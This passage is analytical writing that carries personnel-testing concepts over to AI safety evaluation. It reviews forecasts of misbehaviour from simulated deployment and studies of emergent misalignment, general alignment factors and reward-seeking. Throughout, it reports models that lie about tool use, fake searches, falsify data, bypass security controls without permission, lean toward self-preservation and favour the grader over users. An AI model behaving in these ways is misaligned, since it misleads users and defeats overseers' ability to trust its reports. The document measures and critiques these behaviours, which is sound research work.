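The self-consciousness test correlated .50 with people's self-ratings, so it may have measured how people see themselves rather than what others notice. It was not designed to predict job performance, so it would be unfair to judge construct-driven hiring tests in general by its .02 result.

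On these figures, tests built around a construct have predicted about as well as the older kind, but there is no good evidence that they predict better. The best evidence that they do as well is the average for single-response tests, which comes mostly from laboratory studies. The other studies mostly tested students or current employees. Little is still known about how construct-based tests perform when applicants badly want the job, and this gap matters more for them than for ordinary tests if their answers are easier to guess.

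The comparison of two cross-cultural competence tests and the 2010 meta-analysis by construct had opposite results on whether starting with a construct improves prediction. Both rest on little data, so neither gives a developer much reason to expect a large gain or loss from doing so.

The new tests have been less successful at measuring a single construct. Wang and colleagues report that coefficient alpha ranged from .22 to .66 in one construct-driven personality test and from .55 to .73 in another, so starting with a construct doesn't guarantee consistent items. Their own cooperativeness test predicted task performance almost as well as it predicted how people worked with others. They suggest that cooperation helps people do their tasks when they work in teams, which is plausible, but the test may also measure something broader than cooperativeness.

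The pharmacy could probably switch to a test of knowledge of conscientious behaviour without hiring noticeably worse workers. But it would need to find that Tom also scores low on a different test of the same knowledge before telling him that he doesn't know when conscientious behaviour is effective.

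## Forecasting AI misbehaviour without naming a disposition

A company about to release an AI model has much the same problem as the pharmacy. It wants to predict, from tests alone, how the model will behave in millions of future conversations. It could treat the tests purely as forecasts. If they show roughly how often the model will mislead users about its work, the company can act on that estimate without deciding whether the model is dishonest.

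Applied to AI, the view that prediction is enough holds that a safety evaluation can be worth using if it accurately forecasts a model's propensities, even if it doesn't identify a disposition. A propensity is how often a model behaves in a given way under stated conditions, whatever the cause. A disposition is a lasting property of the model that explains its behaviour across situations, such as a readiness to deceive whenever deception is advantageous. People who hold this view can still accept that models have dispositions.

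### The gap between tests and real use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance on tests before release doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards.

Part of the gap is a problem with constructs, because many tests don't measure the ability they claim to. For instance, a model can find the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. But Bengio and colleagues also describe cases where test results failed to predict how models behaved. In one study, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed. In another, models with strong test results still gave some unsafe or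 ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real medical interactions. Testers also can't anticipate every input. For example, some models that refused a harmful request would answer it when the user put it in the past tense.

A test can also leave out the user's circumstances. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had a language model grade health and financial advice from three leading AI models. With no information about the user, the grader rated the advice 5 out of 7 for safety. The rating fell to 3 when the grader had information that the user was highly vulnerable. The study did not observe what real users did with the advice, so it shows how a gap between test ratings and real outcomes could arise but doesn't measure its size.

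One obvious response is to look more closely at how the model got its result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend this for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. They point out that an agent might pass a safety check because it behaved well or because it reasoned its way to deceiving the tester, and the pass mark would be the same in both cases. The other obvious response is to make the test more like real use, so that predicting real behaviour from the result takes less extrapolation.

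### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has tried the second approach. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. The team takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
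2. The new, unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The team adds any new misbehaviours to its list and freezes the grading instructions for each one. Another model then grades every reply by those instructions, and the share of replies it flags for a misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, the team grades real conversations in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

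Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 to look up a medicine's current price, and it did. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 gets the same request but invents a price and says it found it online. The grader counts one case of "lying about tools". The number is a count of replies that fit a description, even though the category's name sounds like a character flaw.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. It tracked 20 categories, of which 11 were content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment, and most of the others were ways of misleading or stalling the user.

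The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It revised them on April 20, after release, because it had made the simulation more realistic, but nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until April 21.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two other forecasting methods. The first assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous model did. The second uses what OpenAI calls challenging prompts, which are real conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly.

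### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
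| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three forecasts are impressive, but the last three are poor. The simulation predicted almost exactly the increase in lying about tools, which more than tripled. Calculator hacking, which means using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search, was 21 times as common as forecast.

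The GPT-5.4 forecasts were within a factor of two of the actual rate for 15 of the 20 behaviours and within a factor of five for 19. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases studied.

The simulation was much better than challenging prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model, or 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and challenging prompts in 7 (54%), which is close to chance. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and challenging prompts in 16.

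There are only thirteen cases, and three of the six that the challenging prompts got wrong involved extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any extremism prompt, so the test predicted no change each time, and the scoring counted that as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the simulation predicted 9 of 10 correctly and the challenging prompts 7, so its lead is much smaller.

There is still good reason to expect challenging prompts to be poor predictors of misbehaviour in real use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of the challenging prompts about sexual content, but produced disallowed sexual content in only 0.11% of real replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for a later model, warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average use. The prompts are meant to find weaknesses, and a test can do that well and still be useless for forecasting.

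### Why a correlation of .91 is less impressive than it looks

The correlation between forecast and actual rates was .91 across 60 pairs (20 behaviours for each of three models). The team calculated it on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 10 counts the same as going from 10 to 100. This is much higher than the .26 for situational judgment tests, but the two correlations measure different things.

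The .26 measures how well a test distinguishes one worker from another, while the .91 mostly measures how well the simulation distinguishes common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour. Someone who had never met Priya or Tom could forecast that each will be late more often than they will steal medicines. Over a long list of such behaviours, those forecasts would correlate highly with what the two actually did, but would be useless for choosing between them.

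The no-change forecast makes this easy to check. From the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation works out at about .88 for the simulation and .87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. A simple formula shows why the second number is so high. If the old and new rates are equally spread out, then

*r* = 1 − (*s*_change)² / (2 × (*s*_level)²)

where *s*_level is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the rates across behaviours, and *s*_change is the standard deviation of how much those logarithms changed between models. For GPT-5.4 they were about 0.63 and 0.32, so *r* is 1 − 0.10 / 0.79 = .87. Fabricated facts were about 70 times as common as extremism, while most behaviours changed by a factor of two or less, and a forecast that missed every one of those changes would still correlate at .87.

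A company needs to know whether the forecast *changes* track the actual changes. Across the 20 GPT-5.4 behaviours, the correlation between the two is about .4, or about .7 without calculator hacking. These figures are rough because they depend on so few behaviours, and random error in the GPT-5.2 rates inflates them slightly. They suggest that the simulation provides real information about what is new in a model, but that its forecasts are occasionally far off.

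The preregistered test of the same question failed. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat the no-change forecast on average, using a score that penalises forecasts for giving the observed number of cases a low probability. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (*p* = .66). The original March forecasts didn't pass either. Leaving out one behaviour, fabricated facts, would have put the simulation ahead, but a company can't choose which of its forecasts to leave out.

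The team's explanation is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes a forecast of "no change" hard to beat. The simulation was closer than that forecast on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. The explanation is fair, but splitting the behaviours this way favours the simulation. The no-change forecast is bound to do badly on behaviours picked for having changed, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be.

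In the second preregistered comparison, the simulation outperformed rate estimates from challenging prompts (*p* = .047). The team doesn't count this as a confirmed prediction because it found and fixed a mistake in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast like this can go wrong if users ask GPT-5.4 for different things than they asked GPT-5.2. It can also go wrong if the simulation isn't realistic and GPT-5.4 responds to the same request differently there than it would in ChatGPT.

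To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Any difference between those results and its actual behaviour had to come from the simulation, and most of the largest errors came from there. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product, a difference they have since corrected. It won't be clear how much that helps until they publish forecasts for another release.

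The mix of conversations also mattered, though less. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks may explain some of this. The team had sampled from a long period to get a broad mix, but now thinks the most recent conversations would have been a better guide.

Simulation is harder when the model takes actions as well as talking. An agent working on a company's software may read files, run programs and send messages hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, showing a judge a real run and a simulated one and asking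 which was real. At first the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the tool simulator also had access to the original run, a copy of the code from the date of that run, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. The judge would be wrong 50% of the time by guessing.

The claim that a simulation looks real is separate from the claim that it forecasts well, although a realistic simulation should forecast better. The team reports forecasts of how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent but does not compare them with how the model later behaved.

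### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when people were talking to much older models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

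Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked at the same data with five models. Across models and behaviours, forecast and actual rates correlated .65, a figure raised by the gap between common and rare behaviours. They also ranked the models by forecast rate and by actual rate for each behaviour separately, and the two rankings correlated .57 on average. This second result is more informative because it compares models on one behaviour at a time, so knowing that some behaviours are common doesn't help. It is the closest in this work to the usual correlation for a job test, although five models from one company are a tiny sample by the standards of personnel psychology.

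Forecasts based on the public data were poor for six behaviours connected with using tools and completing tasks, with errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations in which a model could misreport what a tool did.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies, and their ranking agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, an auditing tool that generates scenarios to draw out serious misbehaviour. Like the high correlations between work samples and assessment centres that Robertson and Kandola warned about, this agreement between two tests can't show that either one forecasts what models do in use.

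### More like a work sample than a sign

Williams and colleagues' method closely fits Wernimont and Campbell's idea of a sample, though they don't use the language of personnel testing. The new model does part of the job it is about to be given, and the only assumption behind the forecast is that the model will continue to behave in the same way.

Many other safety tests work more like signs. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes one by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Hardly any ChatGPT users ask for help with such a task, so the 0.17% rate doesn't forecast anything in ordinary use. To apply the result there, an evaluator has to infer how willing the model is to falsify data in general, which is a disposition, and then how that willingness will show itself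 elsewhere.

Deployment simulation is also a better sample than a situational judgment test, because GPT-5.4 writes the actual reply instead of picking one from a list, and a grader can check that reply for lies. OpenAI can watch a model answer hundreds of thousands of requests, whereas an employer might watch a mechanic repair one gearbox.

The sample is imperfect because an older model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, and the test stops after one new reply, before the user can react. In early experiments, though, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. The forecast for calculator hacking failed where the simulation didn't match the product, as Asher's idea of point-to-point correspondence would lead one to expect. This failure also shows that a developer can't avoid theory altogether. A developer can easily copy a whole conversation but can't copy everything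 an agent might touch, and so has to decide which parts of the world affect the agent's behaviour.

Sampling can turn up problems nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release. This evidence covers only one fairly common behaviour, which they already knew about when they checked.

### Which release decisions a forecast could support

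Such forecasts are probably most useful for deciding what to fix or watch. If OpenAI had trusted the forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, it could have delayed the release, added a safeguard or told users to check. It could also have estimated how many cases to expect. At 198 cases per 100,000 replies, a service that sends 10 million replies a day would produce nearly 20,000 cases daily. A much higher real rate would be a reason to investigate. OpenAI says it has already used results from the method in deployment decisions and in choosing safeguards.

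Using a forecast to clear a model for release is riskier. For GPT-5.4, nine forecasts were off by a factor of at least 1.5, and all nine were too low. A company willing to accept 20 cases per 100,000 of encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance would have approved the model on a forecast of 10.6, but the actual rate was 32.1. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would also have misled the company. A company with such a limit should require the forecast to be well below it, and no more than a third of it for behaviours where exceeding the limit would be serious.

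Forecasts of a large improvement are especially suspect. For eight behaviours, the simulated GPT-5.4 rate differed from the actual GPT-5.2 rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of these rates then moved in the forecast direction. The other three, for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, were forecast to fall but rose. OpenAI acknowledges that if the method sometimes makes large errors, a large predicted change might just be one of them.

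Some of these errors disappear if the company runs both models through the simulation. The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which is almost no change. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with the 56.0 that GPT-5.2 produced in real use would wrongly suggest a big drop, because the simulation was too low for both models. Williams and colleagues also scored direction by comparing simulated rates with each other, which helps explain why the simulation was better at predicting direction than exact rates.

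The method is more reliable for choosing between two models than for estimating an absolute rate. In September 2026, OpenAI used it to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as bypassing a security control without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Because the tasks and monitor were the same, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and OpenAI had a reason to prefer Astra on this point. The system card came out on the day of release, too early to include evidence of whether the difference persisted in real use.

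Other decisions need more than the forecast. It can't rule out failures too rare to appear in the sample, a limit OpenAI puts at about one in 200,000 messages. It also doesn't show engineers how to stop a model from lying about tools. They would have to find out what produces the lies, perhaps by reading the model's logs, as Kirgis and colleagues recommend. And a low rate of lying about tools doesn't justify telling customers that the model is honest, just as Priya's score of 24 doesn't justify the pharmacy calling her conscientious.

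Williams and colleagues suggest that companies publish their forecasts before release and the outcomes afterwards. AI evaluations would then have a record of predictions that others can check, as good hiring tests do. Their own study includes only one release for which the forecasts were made blind to the outcomes.

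## Whether AI misbehaviour reflects a single disposition

Models that behave well on one safety test tend to behave well on others. A single disposition behind their misbehaviour could explain this, but there are simpler explanations, and researchers have produced models that misbehave badly in one area and hardly at all elsewhere.

OpenAI's deployment simulation forecasts each kind of misbehaviour separately, so evaluators can infer little about sabotage from a low forecast for lying about tools. If both came from one disposition, a company could measure that disposition through behaviours that are common and safe to test, then draw conclusions about rare or dangerous ones.

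### What a misalignment score would have to show

Suppose a developer adds up a model's results on 40 safety tests and publishes a misalignment score of 12 out of 100. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) sets out a procedure for justifying scores for capabilities such as reasoning, and the same procedure applies to misalignment scores.

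Before writing any tests, the developer would draw up a nomological network, as Cronbach and Meehl described. It might include the hypotheses that models which deceive users also tend to hide their abilities from testers, and that neither tendency has much to do with how much chemistry a model knows. The developer would then build a test for each behaviour, check that independently made tests of the same behaviour give similar results, and compare the correlations among all the scores with the network's predictions. If deception scores correlated with chemistry scores but not with scores for hiding abilities, Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests before the network, because test design in machine learning is still immature.

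Freiesleben also thinks these networks are easier to build for models than for people, since researchers can run as many tests as they like on the same model. That is true, but the correlations compare models with one another, so the sample size is the number of models. With 24 models, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, however many tests each model takes.

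Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, is more worried about what the score refers to. Many researchers have given models questionnaires written for people, and the answers can be very inconsistent. In one experiment Lin describes, changing the labels of two moral choices from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent moral preferences. In another, models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

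Lin argues that even stable answers and good statistics don't establish what, if anything, a score refers to in the model. A model may agree that it worries about the future, but anxiety in people presupposes a lasting self with something to lose, and nobody has established that current models have one. On this view, a misalignment score could correlate with many outcomes without measuring a disposition. Lin requires more evidence for stronger claims. A developer who uses a model to sort text needs to show only that it sorts accurately and reliably, while one who calls a model deceptive needs evidence that the word means something when applied to a machine.

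Lin also draws on Borsboom's definition, under which the disposition must exist in the model and changes in it must change the score. Freiesleben considers this too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess an attribute like reasoning rather than just behave as though it did. But Borsboom's definition has a big advantage for AI, because researchers can alter a model and see how its behaviour changes, whereas psychologists can't increase Tom's conscientiousness and test him again.

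### A general factor across 24 models

The best evidence for a single disposition comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from protecting privacy to sabotaging long projects. In one scenario, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience with start-ups and presses the model to drop its criticism. The models wrote their own replies, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from 1 (the model did exactly the wrong thing) to 5 (exemplary). The models' average scores ranged from 2.92 to 4.66.

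Across the 24 models, 95.3% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and the average correlation was .54. Petrova and Burden then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the 37 scores that best captures the differences between models. This total, called the first component, explained 60.2% of the variance, and the next component explained 7.8%. They compare the result to *g*, the general factor that psychologists find in people's scores on mental tests, and suggest that a model's general alignment score might predict behaviours that nobody has tested.

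They also report a coefficient alpha of .978 and take it to indicate that the 37 behaviours reliably measure a common construct. Alpha can't show that, because it depends only on the number of scores and their average correlation. For 37 scores that correlate .54 on average, it comes out at about .98 whatever they measure:

alpha = (37 × .54) / (1 + 36 × .54) = 19.98 / 20.44 = .98

Suppose instead that the behaviours fell into two groups, one of 18 and one of 19, with correlations of .54 within each group and zero between them. There would then be two separate dispositions, but the average correlation would be .26 and alpha would still be .93.

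The size of the first component also follows mostly from the average correlation. When 37 scores correlate .54 on average, the first component has to explain at least (1 + 36 × .54) / 37 of the variance, which is 55%. Petrova and Burden argue that although their sample is small, several indicators point the same way, including alpha, the positive correlations and the size of the first component. These indicators are largely the same finding.

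Another of Petrova and Burden's indicators is parallel analysis, which estimates how large a component would appear by chance. With so few models, random scores can produce a component that explains about 14% of the variance, so they counted only components larger than that, and only the first qualified. But a real second attribute that explained 10% of the variance would have been excluded too, so the result is weak evidence that there is only one attribute.

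### Other reasons for good behaviours to go together

A general factor across AI models describes how models differ from each other. It doesn't show that one thing inside GPT-5.2 governs both its honesty and its care with private data. Likewise, a factor analysis of cars would find a strong general factor, because expensive cars tend to have better brakes, seats and stereos than cheap ones, yet no single part of a car produces all three.

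Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the correlations could arise because developers apply similar training to many behaviours at once. A developer that spends a lot on safety training could therefore improve many behaviours together. The closed models in their sample, which come from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, averaged 4.05, compared with 3.41 for open models, which anyone can download. The 24 models also came from only nine companies, and models from the same company resemble each other, so the effective sample size is smaller than 24.

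Capability is another possible cause. A weak model may reveal someone's private details because it fails to recognise them as private, rather than because of its character. Models differed most on privacy, with average scores from 1.22 to 5.00. Among the 19 models with a capability index, capability correlated .72 with scores on the general factor, so it statistically accounts for about 52% of the variance in alignment. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .4 to .9.

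If capability is related to each behaviour only through the general factor, then by a rough calculation, controlling for capability would lower the average correlation between behaviours from .54 to about .33. Some of the general factor would remain, though safety training could account for it.

The grading may also have pushed the correlations up, because one model, Claude, graded all 37 behaviours. If Claude gives higher marks for a cautious tone, a cautious model will score higher on every behaviour. On 50 conversations that people also graded, Claude's scores correlated .84 with theirs, which is reassuring, but Claude and the human graders seldom identified the same faults. Their agreement on faults was .11, where 1 is perfect agreement.

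Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading on the general factor (a loading is a behaviour's correlation with the factor). The loading was −.113, so self-preservation shares only about 1% of its variance with the factor, and its strongest negative correlation with any other behaviour, −.26, is well within what chance produces with 24 models. These correlations are too weak to support Petrova and Burden's reading that better-aligned models are less inclined to preserve themselves. They are also too weak to support the opposite reading, which the minus sign would suggest if a 5 means exemplary behaviour on these scenarios as on the others. The safest conclusion is that a model's general score does not predict how it will behave when someone wants to shut it down. This is a problem for a general alignment score, because many safety researchers worry about exactly that behaviour.

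### A shared dimension after fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples, all of them insecure computer code. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It looks like good evidence for a single disposition, because training on one narrow task seems to have activated a general tendency to misbehave.

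In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) examined how general misalignment is. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, such as insecure code and incorrect legal advice, producing 104 models. They measured how much fine-tuning had changed eight behaviours in each, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out questions on the subject of the training so that they would not simply be measuring what the models had been taught.

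The behaviours mostly moved together. The first component explained 77.5% of the variance, and all eight behaviours contributed to it in the same direction. The team also estimated how many separate dimensions the eight behaviours amounted to, using a formula equivalent to

effective dimensions = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₈²)

where each *p* is the share of variance that one component explains. Eight unrelated behaviours would give 8, and eight that always moved in step would give 1. The result was 1.63.

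This is stronger evidence than a correlation across finished products, because the same team trained and tested all the models in the same way. Fine-tuning on bad answers also caused the change. When the team trained models on good answers instead, misbehaviour hardly changed.

But the shared dimension may largely reflect how strongly each model reacted to fine-tuning. The team removed the average differences between datasets before running the analysis, so much of the remaining variation was between models, which differed widely. On a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result, Ministral-3-14B moved by .565 on average and Qwen3.8-27B by .001, perhaps because the fine-tuning method altered fewer of Qwen's parts. Similarly, if a pharmacy's staff took different doses of a sedative, those on higher doses would tend to be worse at counting, ruder and less punctual. The differences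 in dose would make these problems occur together, which would reveal little about whether carelessness and rudeness have the same source in a sober worker.

The remaining variation matters considerably in practice. Researchers usually summarise emergent misalignment as the share of bad answers to eight standard questions. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than .20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, and the largest gap in those pairs was usually in deception. Models trained on wrong answers in mathematics averaged zero on the standard questions, although their deception had risen by .31.

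The two studies also disagree about how deception relates to general misalignment. In Petrova and Burden's data, strategic deception had the highest loading of any behaviour on the general factor (.963). In the fine-tuning study, deception was one of the two behaviours that the overall score tracked worst. The studies used different tests and models, but this is still the kind of conflict that Freiesleben's procedure should expose. Nobody can yet say whether the tests are flawed or whether it is wrong to treat deception as part of general misalignment.

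### Misbehaviour that stays in one domain

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models only on advice that was sensible in its own setting, then asked them questions in a setting where the same advice would be bad. For example, a model might learn that farmers choose breeding animals by sex, then be asked about treating men and women fairly. The table shows the range of misaligned answers across the four models.

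| Training examples | Test questions | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selecting animals by sex | Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Animals and soldiers taking physical risks | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The damage stayed mostly within the matching subject. On the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, none of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. A developer who checked only a general misalignment score would have missed the problem.

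The team also looked inside the models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The team averaged these numbers over misaligned answers and over acceptable ones, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction. As expected, adding this direction to the numbers inside an unaltered model made misaligned answers more common. This is the sort of causal evidence that Borsboom asks for and psychologists can seldom get.

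Cosine similarity measures how alike two directions are, from 1 for identical to 0 for unrelated. The similarities between the directions for gender, privacy and physical safety were close to 0. In an earlier study of emergent misalignment, Soligo and colleagues found similarities above .8 between models trained on different kinds of bad data.

Both results could be right, because the training was different. A decent adviser wouldn't give bad medical advice or bad financial advice, so a model might learn one general lesson from both. Choosing a ram and keeping research data have nothing like that in common. The models in Bakman's experiment had probably applied a sensible rule too widely, and there was no reason for one such mistake to resemble another. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and the team designed the questions to bring out the effect.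 But the experiment shows that a model can misbehave often in one domain without any general disposition to misbehave.

The remedies fit this account. For privacy, the team added up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples, and misalignment stayed high. Just 50 examples of good answers about privacy were enough to return it to its original level. If the misbehaviour had come from a general disposition, general safety training would probably have helped more.

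Evidence from models' descriptions of themselves is harder to interpret. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different set of bad examples. They showed each copy descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a badly behaved one and asked which it resembled. The copies trained on bad advice about finance, medicine and extreme sports picked the badly behaved AI at least 96% of the time. The copies trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice always picked the well-behaved one. Yet when these three copies answered each of 350 questions ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions.

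A preliminary analysis of the models' internals found that the direction for harmful behaviour and the direction for describing oneself as misaligned were almost unrelated within each model. This is strong evidence against using a questionnaire to detect misalignment, but weaker evidence against a single disposition, since people can also be unkind without knowing it. The two directions also came from different tasks, with the model giving advice in one and rating itself in the other, so the tasks may explain part of the difference.

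Other results from the same analysis support shared structure. Weckauff and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect harmful answers from the internal numbers of one version, and it did better than chance on all the others. The direction for harmful behaviour was also fairly similar across many of the versions, with similarities of .65 to .81 among those trained on finance, medicine and sports. So training on bad advice about different subjects may well produce a common tendency to give harmful answers, but it doesn't reliably produce a whole character, in which a model both behaves badly and describes itself as bad.

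### Consistent aims or inconsistent errors

If a model had a disposition to pursue some wrong aim, one might expect its failures to be consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. The team defines "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if every failure is the same and 1 if the failures have no consistent direction.

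Incoherence distinguishes between models for which deployment simulation would forecast the same rate of lying. Suppose two models each lie in 1% of their replies. One has a 1% chance of lying on every request. The other always lies on one kind of request, which makes up 1% of the total, and never lies otherwise. When the outcome is either right or wrong and the chance of an error on a request is *p*, bias² is *p*² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Incoherence is therefore .99 for the first model and 0 for the second. Only the second looks as though something specific is making it lie, and an engineer could find out what the requests it lies on have in common.

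Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain the rise.

Size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy general knowledge questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The team also trained very small models to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a mathematical function step by step. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, as if they learned the goal before they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced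 variance, but a model acting in the real world often can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Most of the tasks measured ability, and five different wrong answers to a physics question provide very little evidence about a model's motives. The team also expects bias to dominate when developers train capable models towards the wrong objective, and doesn't think its tasks involved that problem. Inconsistent behaviour is also compatible with a disposition. For example, a model that sabotaged one project in a hundred, chosen at random to avoid detection, would have an incoherence of .99.

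The safety questions are more relevant. They work much like a situational judgment test with would-do instructions, because they ask the model how it would respond to, say, being disconnected, and offer a choice of answers. When the team put one such question to Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly, it switched between A and B on almost every attempt. If Priya tossed a coin to decide whether to count the delivery or go home, the pharmacy couldn't call her careful or careless based on one answer. The team picked this example because the answers were unusually variable, but incoherence generally grew with longer reasoning across the safety questions too.

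An evaluator can deal with the inconsistency by asking the question many times and reporting how often the model chooses A. That rate would be stable, but it wouldn't show what the model would do if someone really tried to disconnect it. The models that Weckauff's team trained on insecure code are a reason not to rely on a model's own account of what it would do.

### Testing for one motive

Researchers can also choose a motive, predict how it would make a model behave, and set up a situation in which other motives would lead to different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

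The motive was to please the grader. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. As long as the grader rewards helping users, a model that aims to help them and one that aims only for a good score will behave alike, so counting how often each behaves well can't distinguish them.

Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then checked whose wishes it followed. Versions from later in the run followed the grader's wishes more, which suggests that the training itself had made the model more inclined to seek reward.

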